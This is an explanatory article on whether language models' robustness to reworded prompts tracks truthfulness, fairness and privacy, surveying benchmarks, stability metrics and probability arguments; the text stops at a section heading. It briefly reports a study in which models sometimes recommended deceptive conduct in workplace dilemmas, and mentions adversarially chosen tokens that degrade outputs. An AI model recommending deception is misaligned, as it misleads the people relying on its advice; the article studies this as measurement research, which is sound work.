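# Does Robustness to Prompt Changes Go Together with Truthfulness, Fairness and Privacy in Language Models?

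## The claim and what would count as support for it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can respond differently when the same question is worded differently. For example, a user could ask "What religion was Mary, Queen of Scots?" or "Which faith did Mary, Queen of Scots, belong to?" A robust model answers "Roman Catholic" both times, with about the same confidence, while a model that lacks robustness might answer "Catholic" to one question and "Protestant" to the other.

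Robustness of this kind is useful in itself. The broader claim is that models or responses that stay consistent under rewording also tend to be trustworthy in other ways, such as stating facts correctly, treating social groups alike and keeping private information private. If this is true, rewording offers an easy test of trustworthiness, because anyone can reword a question and compare the answers without knowing the right one. Checking truthfulness, fairness or privacy directly requires an answer key, matched test cases or a human judge. If the claim is false, people who rely on the rewording test will wrongly trust a model that repeats the same error in every wording.

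### What stays steady in a robust response

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. After "Mary, Queen of Scots, was a Roman", the token "Catholic" might get a probability of 0.97. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is; at zero, the software always picks the most probable token. Since each token becomes part of the text used to choose the next one, a small early change can alter the rest of the answer.

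A prompt perturbation is a small change to the prompt, such as a typo, a synonym or a rewording, that should leave the right answer unchanged. Changing a number in a sum does not count, because the right answer changes too, so a model that kept giving the same answer would be making a mistake.

Token-level robustness is how little the model's next-token probabilities, or the tokens it chooses, change under such perturbations. Researchers can sometimes read these probabilities directly. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two options labelled A and B, one honest and one deceptive, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each letter.

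Answer-level stability is a looser notion that measures how often the meaning of the whole answer stays the same, whatever its wording. A perturbation can change the token probabilities a lot without changing the answer, for example by lowering the probability of "Catholic" from 0.97 to 0.55. The wording can also change while the meaning stays the same. In *Harmonic LLMs are Trustworthy*, Kersting, Vedala and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 about Mary's religion and then repeated the question ten times with a few random invisible characters at the end. GPT-4 originally answered that she "was a Roman Catholic", and in nine of the ten repeats it dropped the "a". On a confusing algebra problem, by contrast, the same procedure produced seven different answers in eleven runs, all of them wrong.

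### The other dimensions, and where robustness sits among them

Each trustworthiness dimension is a separately measured property of a model. Truthfulness is the share of its factual statements that are correct. Fairness means that the model treats and describes social groups without unjustified differences. Privacy means not revealing personal or memorised data, and recognising when sharing information would be inappropriate.

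Three evaluation frameworks have shaped much of this vocabulary. *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. *TrustLLM* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024) named eight dimensions and tested 16 models on six of them, leaving out transparency and accountability because they are hard to benchmark. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced TrustGen, a platform that regenerates its test questions so that models cannot have seen them in training. All three count robustness as a dimension of trustworthiness, but they define it differently.

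| Framework | What it scores in language models | What it counts as robustness |
|---|---|---|
| DecodingTrust (Wang and colleagues) | Toxicity, stereotype bias, three kinds of robustness, privacy, machine ethics, fairness | Resistance to deliberately altered text, to unfamiliar styles and topics, and to misleading examples in the prompt |
| TrustLLM (Sun and colleagues) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics | Keeping up performance under everyday noise and on unfamiliar input; malicious attacks fall under safety |
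| TrustGen (Huang and colleagues) | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, advanced AI risk | Coping with natural noise such as misspellings, emojis and digressions |

Because these definitions count robustness as part of trustworthiness, raising a model's robustness trivially raises its overall trustworthiness. The interesting claim is about the remaining dimensions, so an overall trustworthiness score that includes robustness can't be used to test it.

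The definitions also overlap in less obvious ways. Where robustness means maintaining performance, as in TrustLLM, correct answers count toward the robustness score, so some agreement with truthfulness is expected by definition. TrustGen defines robustness as giving accurate and relevant responses under noise, but its score is the share of responses that stay the same, or that a second model judges equally good, after the perturbation, so a model that gives the same wrong answer both times is not penalized. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes fairness as a form of robustness. If a fairness test consists of changing a person's gender in the prompt and checking whether the output changes, it has a good deal in common with a robustness test, and some agreement between the two scores would be expected from the test design alone.

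The other dimensions also vary between frameworks. For privacy, DecodingTrust includes attempts to extract email addresses from training data, while TrustGen prompts models to help with privacy violations and gives credit only for refusals. Two studies can therefore report a link between robustness and "privacy" but measure quite different behaviour.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that robustness goes together with trustworthiness could be about answers, about models, or about what happens when a developer changes a model, and each version needs different evidence.

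The answer version of the claim is that, within one model, answers whose token probabilities move less under perturbation tend to be more trustworthy. For truthfulness, it would be supported if, for example, 90% of the steadiest answers were correct but only 60% of the least steady. No difference, or a difference in the other direction, would count against it. So would a large number of steady but false answers, such as popular misconceptions that the model repeats however the question is worded. One or two such answers would not matter much, because the claim is about a tendency.

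This version of the claim is hard to apply to fairness, because a single salary recommendation rarely shows unfairness. Detecting it usually requires comparing the recommendation for a woman with the one for an otherwise identical man, so the items to rank are matched sets of answers. A single answer can breach privacy, however. A model that has memorised someone's email address and gives it out however the request is worded would be a counterexample to the claim.

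Yuan and colleagues tested the answer version of the claim for a related property, honesty. They gave six open-weight models dilemmas in which honesty has a downside, such as whether to accept a manager's praise for a teammate's analysis when telling the truth means losing a raise. They then paraphrased each dilemma, sometimes also swapping the order of the options, and counted how often the model's recommendation flipped. Honest recommendations rarely flipped, while deceptive ones flipped much more often.

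The answer version predicts this pattern, but the pattern is limited as evidence for two reasons. First, recommending honest conduct to a user is different from stating true facts. Second, the models leaned towards honesty in about 80% of cases when they answered without reasoning first. A model that picked at random, choosing honesty 80% of the time, would flip 80% of its deceptive answers and 20% of its honest ones, so the lean alone could explain some of the gap.

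The model version of the claim compares whole models. Each model gets one score for robustness and one each for truthfulness, fairness and privacy. If the claim holds, the more robust models should also score higher on the other three. A positive relationship on all three, across many models from several developers, would be good support. A near-zero or negative relationship would count against the claim, and a positive one for truthfulness alone would support only that part. With only a dozen or so models, several of them closely related and from the same developer, a couple of unusual models can create or hide a pattern.

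The intervention version of the claim is that making a model more robust causes its truthfulness, fairness and privacy to improve. A fair test would be to train one copy of a model to respond consistently to reworded prompts, train a second copy for just as long without that goal, and compare both with the original on every dimension. Larger gains in truthfulness, fairness and privacy in the first copy than in the second would support this version. If the first copy became more robust but its other scores did not improve, the intervention version would fail for that training method.

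Existing results suggest that a model can improve in one respect without improving in others. Wang et al., in *Are Large Language Models Really Robust to Word-Level Perturbations?*, found that robustness tends to decrease as developers fine-tune a model, that is, train it further on example responses and human preferences. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* describes how training for fairness may weaken performance on unfamiliar inputs, but it also predicts that some gains will spread. For example, resistance to noise should improve consistency. Neither paper tests the claim directly, which would require deliberately raising robustness and then measuring truthfulness, fairness and privacy.

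An invented example shows how the versions of the claim differ. Two models, North and South, each answer 100 factual questions. An answer counts as steady if its token probabilities barely change under perturbation.

| | Steady answers | Correct among steady | Unsteady answers | Correct among unsteady | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 50 | 45 (90%) | 50 | 25 (50%) | 70% |
| South | 80 | 56 (70%) | 20 | 4 (20%) | 60% |

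Within each model, steady answers are correct far more often than unsteady ones, so the answer version holds in both. But South is steadier than the other model and less truthful, the opposite of what the model version predicts. Now suppose South's developer trains it to stick to its first answer whatever the wording. All 100 answers become steady but still only 60 are correct, so the intervention version fails too. Because every answer is now steady, steadiness no longer helps a user decide which of South's answers to believe, though it was a decent guide before the training.

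### Correlation and shared causes

Two scores are positively correlated when high values of one tend to come with high values of the other. The usual measure is Pearson's correlation coefficient, *r*, which runs from −1 through 0 (no straight-line relationship) to 1 (all the points fall on one rising line). If the model version of the claim is true, *r* between robustness and truthfulness should be positive, but a positive *r* would not explain why the two rise together.

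Capability, meaning general skill at tasks, is the most obvious factor that could raise both robustness and truthfulness scores. A more capable model may be better at treating two wordings of a question as equivalent, and may also answer more factual questions correctly. Both scores would then rise from small models to large ones even if neither affected the other. In Sun and colleagues' evaluation, trustworthiness rankings often mirrored leaderboard rankings of general usefulness, which is a reason to take this explanation seriously.

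One way to check is to compare models of similar capability. Another is to calculate a partial correlation, which estimates how much of the relationship remains once capability has taken its share. Write R for robustness, T for truthfulness and C for capability:

r(R,T given C) = [r(R,T) − r(R,C) × r(T,C)] ÷ √[(1 − r(R,C)²) × (1 − r(T,C)²)]

Suppose robustness and truthfulness each correlate with capability at 0.8. Capability alone would then produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between them. If researchers observe 0.64, the partial correlation, which controls for capability, is zero. If they observe 0.80, it is about 0.44. This result depends on how well capability is measured, and another shared cause, such as careful training by one developer, could still explain any remaining correlation.

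The steadiness and truth of a single answer also share a cause, which is how easy the question is. Kersting and colleagues also asked GPT-4 for 2+2, and it answered "4" to the original and to all ten perturbed copies. It would be odd to say that the steadiness made the answer true. This matters a great deal to a developer who hopes to make a model truthful by making it steady, but hardly at all to a user who only wants to know which answers to believe, because steadiness can be a reliable sign of truth without causing it.

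Greater capability may not improve every dimension, either. Huang and colleagues found that higher general usefulness did not ensure better privacy, and that some larger models refused improper requests less often than smaller models in the same family. If capability explains most of the link, robustness should correlate fairly well with truthfulness across models and weakly or not at all with privacy. A link that covers all the dimensions would be harder to attribute to capability.

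### Who makes the claim

Kersting and colleagues at Visa come closest to stating the claim outright, writing that low values of their instability measure indicate trustworthiness. They assert the answer version of the claim, since their measure compares whole answers by meaning without using token probabilities. Their claim covers only one part of trustworthiness, because human annotators rated the answers for truthfulness and relevance. They are cautious about treating high values as a sign of untrustworthiness, since the answers in one of their examples varied greatly but were all reasonable variants of the truth.

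Other sources make weaker claims. The page *text robustness*, from the model-testing company LatticeFlow, calls inconsistency under rewording "a reliability signal" but leaves out fairness and privacy. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (2024) reports that people commonly describe robustness as a foundation of trustworthy AI, and that it intersects with fairness. Robustness could be a foundation and still be far from sufficient. *Perturbation Effects on Robustness and Individual Fairness* (2024) instead treats robustness and fairness as separable. It has categories for "Robust Biased" and "Unrobust Fair" systems, and argues for evaluating the two properties jointly because a good score on one can hide a failure on the other.

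No published work appears to argue for the full claim that token-level robustness goes together with all three of truthfulness, fairness and privacy. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis whose parts researchers have studied separately, mostly by measuring how stable a model's answers are.

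## How robustness is measured at the level of tokens

Testing the claim requires measuring how much a model's predictions change when the prompt changes. Researchers usually alter the prompt, record the model's predictions for both versions, align the two responses, compute the difference in predictions, and subtract the variation that would have occurred with the same prompt. Each step involves choices, and two reasonable sets of choices can rank the same models differently.

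### Choosing the perturbations

Most studies use a few standard kinds of change, shown here on the earlier question "What religion was Mary, Queen of Scots?"

| Perturbation | Changed prompt | Difficulty it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | What relgion was Mary, Queen of Scots? | The unusual spelling may split into several tokens, which shifts every later token along |
| Word swap | What was religion Mary, Queen of Scots? | The prompt is no longer grammatical |
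| Synonym | What faith was Mary, Queen of Scots? | Near-synonyms can alter the question slightly |
| Paraphrase | Which church did Mary, Queen of Scots, belong to? | Many tokens change, and someone has to check that the meaning survived |

By definition, a perturbation is a small change, and its size can be measured in several ways. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) sets a limit, or budget, on the distance between the original prompt and the changed one. One measure of distance is the number of altered tokens, but this ignores meaning. The paper therefore adds a semantic distance based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two prompts' embeddings. For paraphrases, the paper gives limits of 0.05 to 0.2.

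*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) includes edits that reverse the user's request by swapping one word, such as "max" for "min". A test that gives credit for every unchanged answer would reward a model for ignoring such an edit.

The size of the change also affects the score. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, 100 patient descriptions and asked whether each patient could manage at home. About 6% of the decisions flipped when paraphrases changed 5% of the tokens, and about 14% flipped when paraphrases changed 60%. A robustness score therefore means little unless the amount of rewording is also reported, because the same model will look more robust under light paraphrases than under heavy ones.

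### Flip rate and Jensen-Shannon divergence

The token flip rate is the share of compared positions at which the most probable token changes. In a multiple-choice test, the only position compared is the answer letter, so the flip rate is the share of questions on which the most probable letter changes. The measure is easy to understand and matches what a user sees at temperature zero. But it doesn't measure changes in probability that leave the same token most probable, such as the earlier fall from 0.97 to 0.55 for "Catholic".

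The Jensen-Shannon divergence picks up such shifts. Let P and Q be the next-token probabilities under the original and the perturbed prompt, and let M be their average. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) ÷ M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) ÷ M(k)]

Each sum runs over all possible tokens k. The result is 0 bits when the two distributions are identical and 1 bit when they have no token in common.

Suppose a model chooses between "Catholic", "Protestant" and "Anglican". The probabilities are (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) under the original prompt and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) under the perturbed prompt. The average of the two distributions is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The first sum is 0.0387 and the second is 0.0345, so the divergence, which is their mean, is about 0.037 bits. The flip rate is zero because "Catholic" is the most probable answer under both prompts, even though the probability of "Protestant" has doubled.

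The leading token can also flip when the divergence is small. If the probabilities move from (0.46, 0.44, 0.10) to (0.44, 0.46, 0.10), the leading token changes but the divergence is only about 0.0003 bits, less than a hundredth of the previous figure. A model that often gives its top two tokens nearly equal probabilities will therefore have a high flip rate and a low divergence.

Divergence is much better than the flip rate at detecting small effects. Yang and colleagues ran simulations in which they set the true size of the effect. Divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than its false-alarm rate of about 5%. But computing divergence requires the model's probabilities, which the developers of many commercial models don't release.

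### Lining up two responses

One-letter answers can be compared directly. Longer answers are harder to compare because one extra or missing word shifts every word after it. For example, comparing "Mary was a Roman Catholic" with "Mary was Roman Catholic" position by position pairs "a" with "Roman" and "Roman" with "Catholic", and leaves the first answer's "Catholic" unpaired. The answers differ by only one word, but every position from the third onwards counts as a mismatch.

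Edit distance solves this part of the problem. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, so the missing "a" counts as one edit.

Once two responses have diverged, a difference in their next-token probabilities could come from the change in the prompt or from the different words already generated, and realignment doesn't solve this problem. If one response begins "Mary was" and the other "As a child in France, Mary", their next-token probabilities will differ enormously even if the perturbation has no further effect.

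The usual solution is to score one fixed response under both prompts. Researchers take a response y, often the model's answer to the original prompt, and feed it to the model token by token, first after the original prompt x and then after the perturbed prompt x′. At every position t the model has seen the same earlier words, so only the prompt differs. The average divergence over a response of T tokens is then:

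D = (1/T) Σ JSD[ p(· | x, y before t), p(· | x′, y before t) ]

This makes the positions comparable, but it tends to understate how much the model's own answers would differ. After "Mary was a Roman", nearly any model will predict "Catholic", whatever the prompt. If the perturbation would have led the model to begin its answer with "Mary was a Protestant", the difference shows up at only one position, and averaging over all positions dilutes it.

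Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this dilution in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* They feed the model the same reference text with the clean and the perturbed input, divide the text into segments at punctuation marks, and average the model's internal states within each segment. They then match the two sets of segments to minimize the total difference in meaning, or drift, which allows for segments that have moved or merged. Their score adds the average drift to a term that depends mostly on the segment that drifts most. The second term matters because an average can hide a large change in one important segment, such as one containing a diagnosis. If three segments drift by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the average is only 0.15.

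### Separating the perturbation from chance

When software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, answers vary even if the prompt stays the same. With the earlier probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for the original prompt and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for the perturbed prompt, an answer to one will differ from an answer to the other 56% of the time. But two answers to the original prompt will differ 46% of the time, and two answers to the perturbed prompt 58% of the time. These average 52%, so the perturbation accounts for only about 4 of the 56 percentage points.

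Reading the token probabilities avoids nearly all sampling noise, since the same model and prompt give practically the same probabilities each time. Setting the temperature to zero also removes this noise, but then a tiny shift that reverses the order of two almost equally likely tokens counts as a complete change of token.

Subtracting sampling noise shows whether an edit had an effect, but not which feature of the edit caused it. Yang and colleagues tested four edits to patient descriptions, such as swapping the patient's gender or adding expressive language, on three questions and two Llama models. The effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model. In 12 of those 14, however, it was not significantly larger than the effect of an ordinary paraphrase that changed about as many tokens.

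Counting mismatches is useless for answers of several sentences because two samples almost never agree word for word. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes Distribution-Based Perturbation Analysis for this case. The method works with any model that a researcher can query repeatedly, and it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

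Suppose a researcher samples 20 answers to the original prompt and 20 to the perturbed one, then converts all 40 into embeddings. The 190 pairs of answers to the original prompt show how similar answers are when the prompt stays the same. The 400 pairs with one answer from each prompt show how similar they are when the prompt changes. If the perturbation had no effect, the two sets of similarity scores should have about the same distribution. The effect size is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is the same formula as before applied to similarity scores instead of token probabilities.

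It is harder to tell whether an effect size could be due to chance, because the 590 similarities come from just 40 answers. One odd answer to the original prompt lowers 19 similarities in the first collection and 20 in the second. A test that treats the similarities as independent can therefore give misleading results.

An early version of the method, in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), had this flaw because it shuffled the similarities themselves between the two collections, as if they were interchangeable. The 2025 version shuffles the answers instead. It pools all 40, splits them at random into two groups of 20, recomputes every similarity and the effect size, and repeats this many times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with an effect at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + the number of shuffles). The similarities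 in every shuffled dataset share answers in the same pattern as those in the real one, so the corrected test accounts for the overlap.

This casts some doubt on the percentages in the 2024 paper. The paper reports that paraphrasing a question significantly shifted the answers in 5% of cases for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 35% for SmolLM-135M, a very small open model. The significance test behind these figures was unsound, and GPT-4's 15% had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, though stronger models may well be steadier.

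The 2025 paper applies the corrected test to a medical question with an added instruction such as "Act as a doctor". None of the four medical roles significantly shifted the answers of GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, but the unrelated role "comedian" did shift GPT-4's. Three of the medical roles shifted the answers of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and none of the four unrelated roles did, which is the reverse of the expected pattern.

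For GPT-4, the medical roles had effect sizes of 0.20 to 0.25, none of them significant, compared with 0.32 for the comedian. With so few answers, an effect of about 0.2 can evidently arise by chance, so 0.2 does not mean a fifth of the way to total change. A non-significant result does not establish robustness either, because a small sample can miss a real shift. With a large enough sample, even a trivial shift will be significant.

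### How far an internal state can move

The methods so far change the prompt and compare what comes out. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, look inside the model instead. Just before it predicts a token, a model has condensed the text so far into a list of numbers, its hidden state. It compares this state with a stored list of numbers for each token in its vocabulary and converts the results into probabilities. The Token Constraint Bound estimates how far the hidden state can move before those probabilities change too much:

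TCB = ε ÷ √[ Σ oᵢ² × ‖wᵢ − μ‖² ]

Here oᵢ is the probability of token i, wᵢ is its stored list of numbers, μ is the probability-weighted average of those lists, and ε is the amount of change the researcher will tolerate. The denominator is large when small changes in the hidden state cause large changes in the probabilities.

If only two tokens are possible, with probabilities p and 1 − p, the denominator is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and 0.0099 when one has a probability of 99%. By this measure, the hidden state behind the 99% prediction can move about 25 times as far as the one behind the evenly split prediction.

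Liu and colleagues describe the bound as the largest movement the model can withstand before its leading prediction changes significantly, but the formula limits the change in the whole list of probabilities. It also assumes that the probabilities change in proportion to the movement, which holds only for small movements. The experiments set ε to 1.0, which is large given that two lists of probabilities can be at most about 1.41 apart. For (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a change of about 0.35 is enough to bring the top two tokens level. Since ε only rescales every score by the same factor, the bound can still rank predictions by their sensitivity, but it doesn't measure the exact distance at which the leading prediction changes.

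The ranking can also mislead. When the probabilities are spread thinly over many tokens, each one is small, so the denominator is small and the prediction looks stable. On 309 varied prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B, the bound had a correlation of 0.95 with how widely the probabilities were spread and −0.40 with the top token's lead over the runner-up. A high score in that set often meant that no token had a clear lead, which is when the top token is easy to displace. On 360 prompts that produced confident predictions, the correlation with the top token's lead was 0.62, so the bound fits its description much better there.

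A stable prediction can still be wrong. On one school maths problem, the original prompt gave 100% accuracy and a bound of 8.2. Adding the clarification "7 days" reduced accuracy to zero and raised the bound to 47. Another version, which had no worked examples and included an instruction to break the problem down algebraically, also had zero accuracy, and its bound was about 49,000.

The bound estimates how far the hidden state can move before the prediction changes, but not how far a typo moves it. Liu and colleagues come closest to connecting the two. When they rewrote prompts for ambiguous multiple-choice questions, the average bound rose from 1,983 to 2,734, and the accuracy lost under perturbation fell from 30% to 10%. But they chose the new prompts for accuracy as well as for the bound, so better prompts may explain both improvements. Other researchers perturb hidden states to estimate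 how likely an answer is to be correct.

### Following a perturbation through the model

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured the effects of perturbations both in the output and inside the model. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways, using random characters, keyboard typos, random tokens, random words, synonyms and shuffled tokens. Only some of these count as prompt perturbations in the sense used here, since replacing a word at random usually changes the meaning. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, all far weaker than current chatbots.

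They used two output measures. One was the edit distance between the texts the model generated from the clean and the altered passage, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other was negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the text it is scoring. These are the results for the smallest GPT-2 when 30% of the text was altered:

| Alteration | Edit distance between outputs | Negative log-likelihood (3.92 for clean text) |
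|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.88 | 7.21 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.80 | 7.19 |
| Random tokens | 0.58 | 8.57 |
| Random words | 0.57 | 7.38 |
| Synonyms | 0.42 | 5.43 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.39 | 6.02 |

Random characters did the most damage by edit distance, and random tokens did the most by log-likelihood. Random tokens and random words had nearly the same edit distance but clearly different log-likelihood scores. When Chan and colleagues increased the share of random characters from 30% to 50%, the edit distance between outputs rose to 0.93, while the log-likelihood score improved to 6.73. So two token-level measures can give opposite results on whether a perturbation has become worse.

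Keyboard typos are surprisingly disruptive. At a rate of only 5%, they produced an edit distance of 0.51, compared with 0.13 for synonyms. A typo that human readers barely notice can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. This splitting also makes it harder to compare the model's internal states. They differed most from the clean ones under random characters and typos, but Chan and colleagues caution that part of the difference is misalignment, because the hundredth token of the altered passage may no longer correspond to the hundredth token of the original.

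To find which components carry the disturbance, they ran GPT-2 on an altered passage and replaced the output of one attention head with its output from the clean run. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens. They tested only random tokens and shuffling, which keep the number of tokens the same. Heads that copy earlier tokens into the prediction tended to repair more of the damage when restored. The correlation between a head's copying score and the recovery in log-likelihood was 0.74 for random tokens and 0.60 for shuffling. The correlation stayed positive after they controlled for the head's layer and strength, but they did not claim that copying is the cause.

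Average robustness is also a poor guide to the worst case. Chan and colleagues replaced the same tokens in two ways, with random tokens and with tokens that an algorithm had picked to do as much damage as possible. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, the smallest GPT-2's negative log-likelihood was 11.0 with the algorithm's tokens and 8.5 with random ones. The pattern was the same in all six models.

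### When tokens and answers disagree

Two answers can be worded very differently and still mean the same thing. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Compared position by position, the two sentences differ at all five words. Even with the best alignment, turning one into the other takes four word edits, which is a distance of 0.8 when divided by the sentence length. Adding "not" to "Aspirin is safe for this patient" reverses the advice, but the distance is only 0.14.

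Measures based on token probabilities have the same weakness. Suppose a perturbation changes the probabilities after "Aspirin is" from 0.55 for "safe" and 0.45 for "not" to 0.45 and 0.55, and leaves every other position in the six-word answer unchanged. The divergence at that position is 0.007 bits, and the average over the answer is about 0.001. The model therefore looks almost perfectly robust, even though a user at temperature zero would get the opposite advice.

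Measures of robustness can differ widely on real summaries. Li and colleagues trained BART-base, a small summarisation model, to resist perturbations and then paraphrased the news articles it had to summarise. The edit rate between the old and new summaries was 0.89, so hardly any of the wording stayed the same, yet their overlap with a reference summary changed by less than 1%. For Mistral-7B on biomedical articles, the edit rate was 0.77 after paraphrasing and 0.34 after typos, but the overlap with the reference changed by similar amounts, 9% and 8%. These scores cover whole summaries, so they don't measure how often a single critical fact changed while the rest stayed the same.

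Measures that compare meaning avoid some of these errors but introduce others. The embedding of a sentence can be close to that of its negation, and embeddings also vary with tone and format. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (Li, Kreuzwieser and Peters, 2025) uses embeddings to measure Prompt-Based Semantic Shift, the distance between the embeddings of a model's answers to reworded prompts. The paper describes the instability as token-level because the prompts differ in their tokens, but the measure compares whole answers, as does the anharmonicity score of Kersting and colleagues. Wang et al. instead scored answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict human ratings.

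Across ten tasks and nine models, the average shift ranged from 0.42 for GPT-3.5 and 0.43 for Mistral-7B to 0.64 for GPT-2 Large and 0.65 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. The models' ranking changed little with the choice of embedding model. The absolute values are harder to interpret because they include answers sampled at a temperature of 1.3, which would differ considerably even for identical prompts, and the score does not correct for this. Some rewordings also call for a different style of answer. One of the paper's examples changes "Give a brief explanation" to "Can you walk me through this scan", and a model that gives a longer answer to the second is arguably doing what the user wanted.

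Stability differs from correctness even when the answers are simple labels. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano had the same flip rate under one kind of perturbation, each changing about 19.5% of its answers. Qwen lost 6 percentage points of accuracy and GPT-4.1-Nano lost 8, because more of Qwen's changes were from one wrong answer to another. A framework such as TrustLLM, which defines robustness as maintaining performance, would therefore rate Qwen as more robust.

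## Why stability and trustworthiness might or might not go together

A stable model can be consistently right or consistently wrong, so stability is a good sign only where consistently right answers are more common than consistently wrong ones. The derivations in this section use simple probability to show when to expect this. Except where a source is named, they are original, not published findings about language models.

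### Why the same stability can mean opposite things

Suppose a tester picks a rewording of some item at random, and the model behaves well with probability p. Behaving well could mean stating the right fact or refusing to disclose a phone number. If the tester picks two rewordings independently, the model behaves well on both with probability p² and badly on both with probability (1 − p)². The chance that the two runs agree is therefore:

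agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 at p = 0.9, 0.52 at p = 0.6, and 0.82 again at p = 0.1. It is lowest at p = 0.5. More stable items are better behaved when p is above 0.5 and worse behaved when p is below it.

The answer version of the claim therefore depends on how many items have p above 0.5 and how many have p below it. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. On 20 of them p is 0.6, and on the other 80 the agreement is 0.82, which means p is either 0.9 or 0.1. If p is 0.9 on 60 of those 80 and 0.1 on the other 20, the steadier answers are right 70% of the time, against 60% for the less steady ones. If the 80 divide evenly between 0.9 and 0.1, the steadier answers are right only 50% of the time, and a user would do better to believe the less steady ones.

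Comparing whole models adds a complication, because average agreement also depends on how a model's errors are distributed. A model with p = 0.7 on every question has an agreement of 0.58. A model that is always right on 70% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has an agreement of 1. Both are 70% accurate. In general, if m is the average of p over all questions and v is its variance:

average agreement = 1 − 2m(1 − m) + 2v

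A model can therefore look more stable than another because it is more accurate or because its errors are concentrated on fewer questions.

These formulas describe answer-level stability. Token-level robustness is even less informative about accuracy. If a model gives "Catholic" and "Protestant" a probability of 0.5 each under every wording, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero, so the model is perfectly robust at the token level. Yet two sampled answers will agree only half the time, and half of its answers will be wrong.

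### Scattered errors and shared misconceptions

Most factual questions have many possible wrong answers, so two wrong answers need not match. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that two independent answers match is p² plus the sum of the squared probabilities of the wrong answers. If the errors are spread evenly over k wrong answers, this is p² + (1 − p)²/k.

| Chance of a right answer | Agreement if every error is the same | Agreement if errors are spread over nine answers |
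|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.10 |

When errors are scattered across k wrong answers, the accuracy at which the relationship reverses falls from 0.5 to 1/(k + 1). For nine wrong answers that is 0.1, the accuracy of blind guessing among ten options. Stability is then a good sign at almost every level of accuracy. The algebra problem that Kersting and colleagues gave to GPT-4 fits this pattern, since the wrong answers kept changing and the instability correctly indicated that they were unreliable.

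A model that repeats a common misconception can be consistent but wrong. If 80% of its answers to a question repeat one popular error, 10% are right and 10% repeat a different error, two independently sampled answers will match 66% of the time. On a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 70% of the time, they will match only 58% of the time.

There are reasons to expect language models to give some stable false answers, though experiments are needed to show how often they do. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes "knowledge overshadowing", in which common knowledge suppresses rarer knowledge as a model generates text. A model asked where an obscure scientist was born might then give the birthplace of a film star with the same name, however the question is worded. The survey also covers the argument that standard benchmarks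 reward guessing by penalising expressions of uncertainty.

### What disagreement rules out

Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If a question has a single right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so a pair of answers that disagree includes at most one right answer. If a fraction d of pairs disagree, then:

mean accuracy ≤ (1 − d) × 1 + d × ½ = 1 − d/2

This limit holds even if the answers are not independent, and calculating it requires no answer key. In the patient study by Yang and colleagues, about 14% of Llama's decisions flipped under heavy paraphrasing. If each patient has one right decision and the paraphrases preserved it, Llama's average accuracy over the original and paraphrased descriptions was at most 93%.

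More wordings can give a tighter limit on accuracy. If a model answers ten wordings of a question and gives one answer six times and another four times, at most 60% of its answers are right. The pairwise formula gives a looser limit of 73%, because 24 of the 45 pairs disagree.

When d = 0, the limit on accuracy is 100%, so a model whose answers never change could still have any level of accuracy. The limit doesn't hold if the tester counts "Catholic" and "Roman Catholic" as different answers, and it doesn't apply to requests for advice, where two different answers can both be good.

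### Calibration as the favourable case

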